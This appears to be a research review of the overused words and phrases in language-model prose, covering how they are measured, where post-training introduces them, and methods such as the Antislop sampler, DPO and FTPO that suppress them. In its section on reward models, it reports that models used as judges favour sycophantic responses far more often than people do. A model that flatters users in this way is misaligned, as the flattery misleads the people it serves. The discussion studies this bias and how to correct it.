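Publicity may have contributed to the decline of the famous words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) dates their decline in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv to April 2024, and suggests that many researchers had just learned which words looked suspicious and removed them. If so, the decline partly reflects authors editing their papers, and is weaker evidence of how the models had changed. SlopBench avoids this problem by counting words in the models' own responses, but it has no older models for comparison.

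A developer who kept using a list from 2023 could record steady improvement while a new tic spread unnoticed. The list needs to be rebuilt regularly from the latest model's responses, by ranking all words and phrases on how often they appear there relative to a human corpus. The comparison should include words that models use too little, because a list of overused words would not reveal that a model had stopped using plain ones. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that "good", "show", "happen", "bigger" and "kind" had become less common in papers.

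The scoring rule matters as much as the list of expressions. In SlopBench, an expression scores 0 at or below the human rate and 100 at three times that rate or more. For em dashes in essays, the score therefore reaches 100 at 0.078 per 1,000 words. A model that cut its use from 10 to 1 per 1,000 words would still score 100, so if the score were used as a training reward, the model would get no credit for removing 90% of its dashes. Most expressions on the list show the same all-or-nothing pattern. Across 64 combinations of expression and type of writing, only one median score fell between 0 and 100, apart from three that were automatically set to 50 because the human rate was zero.

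### Is the vocabulary of AI prose poorer?

Researchers can also measure variety without a list of suspicious words. The simplest method divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, but this ratio falls as a text gets longer. Under the vocabulary growth formula given earlier, with β at 0.5, a text four times as long has twice as many different words, so its ratio is half as high. A long chatbot response would therefore score lower than a short human email even if both writers had the same vocabulary. A measure called MTLD reduces this problem by calculating roughly how many words a text runs on average before repetition pushes the ratio below a fixed threshold. A higher score means more variety.

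Roongta and colleagues considered adding MTLD to their benchmark but left it out because all 18 models scored higher than people in all four kinds of writing. Emails allow the fairest comparison because the human and AI texts were similar in length. On emails, the models scored from 107.3 to 149.8, and people scored 101.5. Many of the tweets and chat messages were too short for a reliable score.

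Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared opening paragraphs from The New York Times with versions that two generations of models wrote from the real headline and first three words. The older models, from 2023, were base models, while the newer ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had been through post-training. The newer models' writing was less varied than both the older models' and the journalists'. The journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

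The two studies counted different things. Gude and colleagues sorted words into detailed grammatical categories, such as a verb that takes an object, and measured variety with the Shannon index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of words in category i. Four equally common categories give an H of 1.39, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.94. Replacing repeated uses of "house" with "dwelling", "residence" and "abode" raises MTLD but doesn't change the grammatical index, because all four words are ordinary countable nouns. A model can therefore have a large vocabulary and still rely on a few grammatical categories.

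Roongta and colleagues used casual messages and blog posts as their human writing, while Gude and colleagues used news reports, which are professionally edited and full of names, dates and quotations. The newer models tended to leave out such details, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. GPT-4o also used very few em dashes, which also suggests how much a tic can depend on genre. The news reports are a human corpus, although Roongta and colleagues say that Gude and colleagues did not compare models with one. The journalists used more varied grammatical constructions than any of the models, but the older models surpassed them in the variety of word categories.

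About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words. The share was slightly higher for the older models but only 1% to 4% for the newer ones. A reader could find the newer models' prose monotonous even if it contained many rare words.

Measuring variety within a text also doesn't detect repetition between texts. Mistral Large's MTLD scores were average among models, but it started nearly all its responses to a task the same way. A reward for varied vocabulary could fail to reduce that repetition and encourage the model to use rarer synonyms.

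The newspaper comparison can't show whether post-training caused the loss of variety, because the two generations also differed in size, training data and, in some cases, developer. Their prompts differed too, since a base model can continue a headline, while the newer models had instructions to write a paragraph of two or three sentences. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

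## Where in training the disliked style enters

Users may dislike habits that earlier raters approved of. Raters could have rewarded those habits during preference training, but a model could also have learned them from its pretraining text or from the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning. Researchers try to separate these causes by comparing models before and after training, and by asking people to choose between texts that differ in only one respect.

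### The same openings, before and after post-training

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of 500 human texts, including news articles, student essays and short stories. They compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation and filtered out base-model text that had broken down.

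The AI detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Language models wrote both sets, so the detectors were reacting to something that post-training changes. But the detectors' makers probably trained them mostly on chatbot output, so the low rates for base models don't show that a reader would mistake their text for human writing.

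The instructions also differed. The base models continued a text, while the post-trained models received a request such as "Write a news article about the following", along with the opening to use. In a test of three pairs, both models received the same raw text, and the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained model. The format therefore explains only part of the gap.

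The researchers also measured how much each continuation overlapped with a huge collection of text from before 2023. Starting at each word, they found the longest run of words that appears somewhere in the collection, then averaged the lengths:

overlap density = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

Here N is the number of words and Lᵢ is the length of the longest match starting at word i. Suppose the text is "the cat sat quietly", and the collection contains "the cat sat" and "quietly" but not "sat quietly". The four matches are 3, 2, 1 and 1 words long, so the density is 1.75.

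For news, the density was 11.7 for the human continuations, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the post-trained ones. The order was the same in all five kinds of writing, though for opinion pieces the base and post-trained models were close, at 5.1 and 4.8. The human scores are high partly because the collection covers some of the sources the human texts came from. A low score also isn't necessarily a fault, since a string of old clichés would score higher than original writing.

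Post-training also made the text much better in other ways. An AI judge preferred the post-trained continuations to the base ones in about 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance. A developer therefore can't fix the style by going back to the base model without losing these improvements.

Part of the style can be located inside the model. In seven of eleven models, removing one direction from the internal activations cut Pangram's flag rate by 73 to 98 points, with some loss of quality.

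### Two scores for individual words

Detectors don't show which words changed, so Juzek, Ming and Hernandez developed two scores for individual words in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026). They gave base and post-trained models from six families the first halves of 42,000 biomedical abstracts from 2012 to 2021, and compared the models' continuations with the real second halves.

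For each word, they calculated the share of continuations that used it at least once within a 50-word window. The fixed window stops longer texts from having more chances to include a word, and one text that repeats a term ten times counts only once. The Lexical Alignment Score is then

model's share − human share

If a word appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones, its score is 0.08. A negative score means the model uses the word too little. To score a whole text, the researchers square the scores of its words, average them and take the square root, so overuse of one word can't cancel underuse of another.

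The second score, the Triangulated Preference Shift, estimates how much of the overuse arose after the base model. With H, B and I as the shares for human text, the base model and the post-trained model, it is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose the shares are 10% for people, 12% for the base model and 20% for the post-trained model. The post-trained model's share is 10 points above people's and 8 above the base model's, and the base model's share is 2 points above people's, so the score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the base model's overuse twice. If the base model's share were 15%, the score would be zero even though post-training had added five points.

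The two scores help distinguish words that base models already overused from words whose overuse arose mainly in post-training. Post-trained models overused "suggest" by 0.093 on average, but base models already overused it by 0.096. "Furthermore" had an alignment score of 0.077 and a shift of 0.075, so nearly all of its overuse arose in post-training. "Additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" also had large shifts.

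In five of the six model families, post-training brought overall word use closer to people's, partly by reducing words the base models overused, such as "result". But when Juzek and colleagues counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of words critics of AI prose usually single out, post-training had moved word use further from people's in four families.

The word "these", which hardly anyone complains about, had the highest alignment score, at 0.162. The score favours common words because it is a difference, not a ratio. A rare word that went from 1 in 10,000 windows to 50 in 10,000 would be 50 times as common but score only 0.0049, though readers might well notice it more.

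Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the researchers compared base models with finished ones that had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Either stage could have produced the shift.

### The history of "delve"

This work grew out of an older question about why ChatGPT used "delve" so much. In 2024, one popular explanation was that companies had hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common in everyday English. Juzek and Ward checked corpora from different English-speaking countries and found no variety of English in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because most of the regional corpora contain only about a million words, so a rare word might appear just a few times.

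They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The base model predicted both kinds about equally well, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's much better than people's. This is consistent with the vocabulary coming from post-training. But when they asked people to choose between abstracts with and without such words, the results were inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve" by then.

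A year later, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They identified words that Llama 3.2 used more after post-training, and had the model write many versions of the same abstracts. They then chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of those words and the other with few. They excluded "delve" and 20 other notorious words. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to approximate the people who rate responses for AI companies.

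The participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their regression allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval would run from about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The regression's very small p-value comes from testing whether the preference differs from 0% rather than 50%.

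Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the largest changes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, training would multiply the odds of the preferred wording by about 2.6. "Firstly" became roughly 50 times as common in Llama after post-training, which would require a preference of about 60%. A smaller β or repeated rounds of training could explain the difference, but so could example responses that were already full of such words.

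The experiment also can't show that the raters' region matters, because it had no comparison group from other regions. Juzek and Ward mention other possible causes. Raters are often young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. People who skim an unfamiliar text may also take certain words as a sign of quality.

### A null result

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training doesn't cause the disliked style. He had 13 models write about subjects such as remote work and climate change, and counted 24 features, including bullet points, semicolons and "delve into". He divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large human corpus and averaged the ratios. An average of 1 would match human use, though underused features could offset overused ones.

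| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, post-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The base models already differed greatly from the corpus, and none of the four changes is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that training on human preferences neither creates nor worsens the style.

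That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The ratio rose in three of the four pairs, more than doubling each time, and a test on 24 widely varying ratios has little power to detect even a large change. One feature can also dominate the average. OLMo's post-trained version used headings about 2,100 times as often as its human corpus did, which accounts for 87 of the average of 104.6. Headings are about 800 times rarer in that corpus than in the one used for most other models. Measured against the latter, OLMo's ratio for headings would be about 2.6.

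Mahapatra's explanation of the style helps reconcile his results with the others. He points out that chatbots mostly write explanatory text, whereas a training corpus contains many kinds of writing. An essay on remote work will probably have more headings and uses of "in conclusion" than an average web page, whoever writes it. In his comparison, text from both base and post-trained models therefore differs from the corpus in genre, and this large difference can hide a smaller one between the models. Anand and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing continuations of the same text.

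Different habits may also enter at different stages. Base models already overuse "suggest", while the overuse of "furthermore" appears later in training. Em dashes can even become rarer after post-training. Freeburg found four in about 8,200 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in the post-trained version, while an OpenAI model used 14 per thousand words. OpenAI's base model isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many of those dashes post-training added.

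Two findings suggest that the training stages affect style differently. In two model families with versions saved after each stage, the internal direction that Anand and colleagues removed was generally most important after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added more in some kinds of writing. An experiment summarised by Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers, while direct preference optimisation, a method of preference training that needs no separate reward model, reduced it. After post-training, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all meant the same thing. These are factual questions, so some of that agreement is desirable.

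A model could therefore learn a polished style from examples and then come to use it more consistently through preference training. To test this, researchers would have to train several copies of one base model on different examples or preference data, and give every saved version the same prompts. Even if most of the style came from the examples, human approval could still be an indirect cause, because developers often take their examples from earlier models that may have been through preference training.

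### How reward models exaggerate

Raters' choices influence the chatbot through a reward model, which can exaggerate or misrepresent their tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o wrote a response and then rewrote it with more of the feature. For example, a plain answer about exercise and blood pressure might become one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change other things, such as rhythm or small errors, so GPT-4o then rewrote the altered version back into a plain one, and the researchers compared the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

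The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than chance. They agreed most on structure, because people also liked lists. Language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

All four reward models learned from the same collection of preferences. In a sample of it, when only one of two responses contained a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned the jargon preference exactly would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18. It would then score the jargon version higher in every otherwise equal pair, although people would choose it only slightly more often than the plain one. Always choosing the higher-scoring response therefore exaggerates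 a slight preference. But this can't explain why the models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs, which means that people usually preferred the plainer or more specific version when nothing else differed. In the original data, jargon probably often came with better answers.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature and rewrote the losing response to add it. They then trained the models further on these pairs and ordinary ones. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied.

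| Feature | What the rewrite added | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Unnecessary technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Length | More words for the same content | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Praise for the user and agreement | +3.8 points |
| Structure | Lists in place of prose | +4.7 points |

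The reward models already favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did, and lists about as much, so penalising these features overcorrected. With only 100 pairs per feature, the two increases amount to four or five pairs each and could partly be noise. The winning response in each training pair was also already better for other reasons, so a reward model could rank many pairs correctly without learning anything about jargon. Pairing a response with a jargon-filled version of itself would train the model against jargon more directly.

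Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed after the correction. This suggests the reward models remained generally useful, but the test doesn't measure how a chatbot trained with them would write.

### A preference for the familiar

Raters who prefer conventional text can also narrow a model's style, even if they favour no particular phrase. In 2025, researchers traced part of the loss of variety to this preference and called it typicality bias, according to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). *OffsetBias* (2024) described a similar bias in AI judges, which favoured responses containing commonly known facts over responses that followed the instructions more precisely.

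The solution given earlier for preference training shows why this matters. Suppose raters give every response a small bonus of a × log p, where p is its probability under the starting model, and otherwise consider the responses equally good. Multiplying p by exp(r/β) then gives a new probability proportional to

p^(1 + a/β)

If a and β are both 0.1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that was four times as likely to compare time to a river as to a weaver becomes 16 times as likely, even if nobody prefers the river comparison. Another round with the same settings would make it 256 times as likely.

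*Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that text deliberately sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a rater who distrusts strange wording will often be right. The paper's main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Replacing human raters with a base model would therefore probably not remove the preference for predictable writing.

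### The hundredth appearance

As the earlier example of over-optimisation showed, a reward model keeps rewarding a phrase after readers have tired of it. Suppose a neat phrase gives a reader 0.2 points of enjoyment the first time, and 0.02 less with each later appearance. By the eleventh appearance it adds nothing, and the hundredth lowers the reader's enjoyment by about 1.8 points. The hundred appearances together lower it by 79 points, but a rater who saw the phrase once would accurately report a gain of 0.2.

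Research on raters usually measures something close to that first impression. In four of the five studies by Bharadwaj and colleagues, each person could judge at most three pairs. Juzek and Ward's participants saw up to 20, and there are hints that a conspicuous word lost its appeal. People chose the version with more of the overused words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and "nuanced" might have fitted those abstracts badly.

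Adding raters makes the average first impression more reliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.241 for one person's rating of a text, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

k × 0.241 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.241)

Three raters would give a reliability of 0.49 and nine would give 0.74, which fits the paper's estimate that good reliability takes about nine times as much annotation. But nine raters who are each seeing the phrase for the first time still can't report how it reads to someone who sees it every day.

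Comparisons also become less informative as a habit spreads. If 90% of a model's responses contain a phrase, both responses in a random pair will contain it 81% of the time, and a rater who is sick of it cannot vote against it. Only 18% of pairs would offer a choice between a response with the phrase and one without it. A developer could create more such pairs by removing the phrase from one copy of a response, and show them to the same people over several weeks.

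### Who the paid raters are

AI companies rarely say who their raters are, and Juzek and Ward report that all the major companies obscure the details of the process. They also report that companies often recruit in the Global South and that raters tend to be young, with many underpaid and working under stress. Much of the public information comes from journalists and covers several kinds of work. One well-known investigation found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, which is a different job from choosing the better-written response.

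Job advertisements give some idea of the language work. Arends and Cleary, writing for the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, examined more than 5,770 postings by Mindrift, a company that recruits freelancers to train AI. The postings had only 238 different titles, among them "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor", and applicants normally had to submit a CV and state how well they knew the language. The advertisements show whom the company wants to attract, but not who does the work or which models their judgements affect.

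The Global South is also not a single pool of raters. Techsoma, an African technology site, reports that much annotation work is concentrated there, but that workers in African countries face access restrictions that Western workers do not. People living in the United States and Britain judged most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. A developer who trains on data from one group and tests on another could mistake a difference in taste for a fault in the reward model.

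Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting a more diverse group of raters or rebalancing the data afterwards. That would help if raters prefer certain words because of their age or region. If they prefer those words because they are skimming text on subjects they don't know, new recruits doing the same job would probably make the same choices. In that case, giving raters more time to read and subjects they understand would help more.

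## Training a model away from listed phrases

A developer who already knows which phrases annoy users has more direct options than recruiting different raters. The developer can tell the model to avoid the phrases, block them while the model writes, or retrain the model to stop overusing them. All three methods need a list, and the model may start overusing a phrase that isn't on it.

### Telling the model to stop

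Telling a model to avoid a phrase may work only part of the time, as the forum user who banned "it's not X, it's Y" found. Freeburg explicitly told models not to use em dashes. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words, more than the average in the human essays mentioned earlier, and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57.

A model is more likely to break a ban on a word it already tends to use. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model broke a ban on the obvious word in 5% of answers when its normal chance of giving that word was below 20%, and in 44% when the chance was 80% or more.

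The ban still helped most with the words the model strongly favoured. Rana's figures imply that it cut their probability by about 56 percentage points on average. It made almost no difference on average for words that had less than a 20% chance of appearing, and may have made them slightly more likely.

Banning a word by name can backfire because the ban puts the word into the text the model is continuing. In Rana's test, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed and 13% of those where it worked. But most failures happened because the ban didn't lower the probability enough.

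*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rebound in most of nine open models after the instruction "do not mention X". GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. The paper's main measure compares the banned word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text, so some of the rebound may come from the recent mention of the word rather than the ban.

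Rana's prompts called for one-word answers, while a long response gives a model many chances to use a banned phrase. If a ban failed 5% of the time at each of 20 independent chances, the phrase would appear in 64% of responses.

Leaving the phrase unnamed doesn't solve the problem either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd names in stories, without saying which ones, and found no reliable change in how often names recurred.

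### Blocking phrases as the model writes

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The simplest way to block a token is to lower its logit so far that the model never chooses it.

Banning a word's first token also blocks unlisted words. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. *Antislop*, which Samuel Paech and three colleagues published in October 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests token bans on lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns. With the longest list, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, compared with about 68 for the unrestricted model.

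Paech and colleagues' alternative, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength of the ban, s, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (effectively total). Suppose a model is writing an essay on weaving, and the next word is "tapestry" with a probability of 0.99. Setting s to 0.2 lowers that probability to 0.0099, but the next-best word, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The sampler ignores candidates less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it still chooses "tapestry". In a story where several other words would fit, the same ban would usually remove "tapestry". With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them.

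The sampler can also use search expressions to block sentence patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y". In one test, it reduced these patterns to zero. But if the researchers used the same expressions to block the patterns and to count them, the count would necessarily be zero, even if the model still made the same empty contrast in wording that the expressions miss.

This backtracking is slow. A list of 1,000 patterns cut generation speed by 69%, and a list of 8,000 cut it by 96%. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few uses need such long lists. They use the sampler mainly to produce training data, so that the model can learn to avoid the phrases without the sampler.

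### How Antislop builds its training data

The process starts with a profile of one model. The model writes 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit, and a program compares how often each word and short phrase appears in them with how often it appears in human writing. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people did. It used "heart hammered ribs" (counted without small words such as "against") about 1,200 times as often.

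The most overused items go on the ban list. In the published settings, a list of 2,000 contains 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. Some of these items never occur in the human texts, so they have no ratio.

Next, the model writes stories from the same prompts with the sampler switched on. Whenever the sampler detects a banned phrase, the program saves the text before the phrase, the phrase's first token, and several plausible alternatives to that token. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The program discards cases with fewer than four alternatives and thins out examples of the most frequently detected phrases so that a few phrases don't dominate the training.

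The preference comes entirely from the ban list, with no human ratings, so the method treats every listed phrase as a fault, whether or not readers mind it. Paech and colleagues acknowledge that the method could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommend that someone check the list before using it.

### Direct preference optimisation

The standard way to train on such pairs without a separate reward model is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the formula given earlier for the best new model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

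r = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss for one pair is

−log sigmoid(β × log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β × log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

Here w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model. Training lowers this loss by making w more likely and l less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

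DPO normally compares a whole preferred response, w, with a whole rejected response, l. If w avoids "tapestry" but is also shorter and mentions a dog, DPO trains the model toward all three differences.

Training on single tokens removes that problem, but the loss still depends only on how far w has gained on l, whatever happens to other tokens. Suppose a model opens stories with A 40% of the time, B 20% and other openings 40%, and the training pair prefers B to A. If training cut A to 4% and B to 10%, the other openings would rise to 86%. With β at 0.1, the loss would improve from 0.69 to 0.62 even though the preferred opening became half as common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* uses "probability displacement" for the case where the probabilities of both responses fall towards zero. In this report, displacement means that a new tic replaces a suppressed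 one, which probability displacement could cause because the lost probability moves to other responses.

DPO's loss also keeps falling as the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected text widens, so training has no natural stopping point. If a phrase starts with a very high probability, training must change the model a lot before another wording becomes more likely, and training past that point can damage the rest of the model's writing.

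### Final Token Preference Optimization

Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to limit this damage. It trains on one position at a time, and its loss has three parts:

total loss = preference + λ₁ × target + λ₂ × rest

The target tokens are the rejected token and its alternatives. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third parts, and are 0.05 and 0.4 in the published settings.

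| Part | What increases it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | An alternative whose logit isn't at least 2 above the rejected token's | To make the alternatives more likely than the banned phrase, then stop |
| Target | A target token whose logit has moved more than 0.5 from its starting value | To let these tokens move, but not too far |
| Rest | Any change in the logits of all other tokens | To keep the rest of the vocabulary as it was |

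For each alternative, the preference part uses

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the alternative's logit minus the rejected token's, and m is the required lead of 2. The program averages this over the alternatives, giving each one a weight that shrinks to zero as its lead approaches 2. With a lead of 2, an alternative is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. If "Elara" had four alternatives and each was 7.4 times as likely, "Elara" would get about 3% of the probability that the five names share. The model could still use the name occasionally.

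The other two parts penalise the square of each logit's change. Paech and colleagues chose this over the KL penalty because probabilities must add up to 1, so making "Elara" less likely makes other tokens more likely. A penalty on probabilities would also penalise those changes, even in tokens that have nothing to do with the name.

They tested some of these safeguards by changing them. When they raised the lead at which training stops from 2 to 16, training removed 98% of the banned phrases, but the model's writing score fell from 68 to 20 and its stories became repetitions of a single word. Without the target part, the score was 40. With eight times the usual target weight, the score was 70, but training removed only 56% of the banned phrases.

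Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* has since adapted the method to small reasoning models that get stuck repeating themselves, by training them on the token that begins each loop.

### What the training changed

The main experiment compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same single-token pairs and ban lists of three lengths. The table gives scores for school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), vocabulary variety relative to the original model, and the quality of single stories and of very long ones.

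| Training and list size | Banned phrases removed | Maths | Knowledge | Variety | Story quality | Long-story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.8% | 59.0% | 100 | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 87.6% | 55.9% | 101 | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 88.0% | 56.5% | 98 | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 88.9% | 59.2% | 95 | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 84.7% | 54.1% | 91 | 63.0 | 36.6 |
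| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 86.1% | 54.9% | 82 | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 86.4% | 57.1% | 74 | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more of the banned phrases than DPO and did less damage on every measure at each list size. FTPO still lowered the knowledge score by about 3 points with the shortest list, but the score didn't change with the longest. There is no obvious reason a longer list would do less harm, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

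With lists of 1,000 patterns, FTPO removed 89% of banned phrases from Mistral Small and 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was more prone to repetition and other damage after this kind of training, so the researchers changed only its final layer.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages DPO because most of it uses a β of 0.1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. With β at 1 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO's writing score fell by less than 1%, but it removed about 75% of the banned phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO.

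AI judges gave all the quality scores. GPT-5 rated the single stories on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the long ones. These criteria can help detect a damaged model, but a judge that reads one story at a time misses repetition across stories, as human raters do. No one asked human readers whether they preferred the new stories. Paech and colleagues suggest repeating the quality tests with human raters.

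### What replaces a banned phrase

In the story openings example, if the developer removes A and rescales the remaining probabilities, B rises from 20% to 20/60, or 33%. A program that counts only A would report a 100% reduction, although one story in three now opens with B.

Variety has still improved. If the other openings are all different, the chance that two random stories share an opening falls from 20% to 11%. But if another opening, C, originally accounted for 10% of stories, banning B as well would raise C to 25%, so the developer would have to check again after each ban.

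FTPO stops promoting B once B has a sufficient lead over A, but continues to promote rarer alternatives until they have the same lead, so it doesn't simply rescale. This could leave B below 33%, but whether it does in practice would need to be measured.

*Antislop* reports little about what replaces the banned phrases. The figure of roughly 90% counts only phrases on the ban list, and the paper doesn't list the phrases that became more common after training. Its variety score would probably fall if the model's vocabulary shrank badly, but would barely change if the model began to overuse a new name.

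One result does include unlisted words. The researchers made a new profile of the 200 words and phrases that an FTPO-trained Gemma overused most, and found it closer to the profiles of human authors than any other model's was. This suggests that the words and phrases the model overused had become less typical of AI. But the comparison uses the order of the items on each list, so it doesn't show how heavily the trained model overused the items on its new list.

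According to Paech's *Auto-Antislop*, the software profiles the text again after each round and updates the ban list. But with the published settings for the list of 2,000, it runs one round without bans and one with them, and adds nothing to the list automatically after the first profile. The second profile is based on text written with the sampler, before the model is trained with FTPO, so a developer who wants to find phrases that have replaced the banned ones has to profile the finished model too.

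The same settings also switch off the search expressions for "it's not X, it's Y", so the FTPO results don't show whether training can remove the sentence pattern that forum users complain about most. Paech's description of a larger trained model, *gemma-3-27b-it-antislop*, says the method targets words and phrases, "not stylistic or thematic slop".

### Direct tests of displacement

Few training studies from 2025 or 2026 measure displacement directly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues come closest, because they tested that larger model, an FTPO-trained Gemma 3 27B, with a measure that needs no ban list. In about 200 stories, the chance that two random characters shared a name was 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary Gemma. "Tiber" remained the most common name but fell from 68 characters to 47. "Elara", previously second with 42, dropped out of the top three, and "Flora" entered it with 15.

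Training therefore roughly halved the repetition. It also halved the concentration of common sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged, perhaps because the method builds its ban list from English stories. These figures come from a single run of one trained model.

The researchers' test of forbidden names, mentioned earlier, provides more evidence, although it involved no training. Each model had to avoid its own 20 most common names. On average, the chance that two characters shared one of those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the chance that they shared some other name rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, so new names cancelled about 18% of the gain. The most common name's share of characters also fell, from 21% to 8% on average. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare the shift to new names to squeezing a balloon, and say that the new names concentrate just as heavily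 as the old ones, but that is true of only some models.

When the prompt listed names to avoid, the chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. The model gave few characters a proper name without the list, but named many more with it, calling 78 of them "Zorvath" and 73 "Zephyrine".

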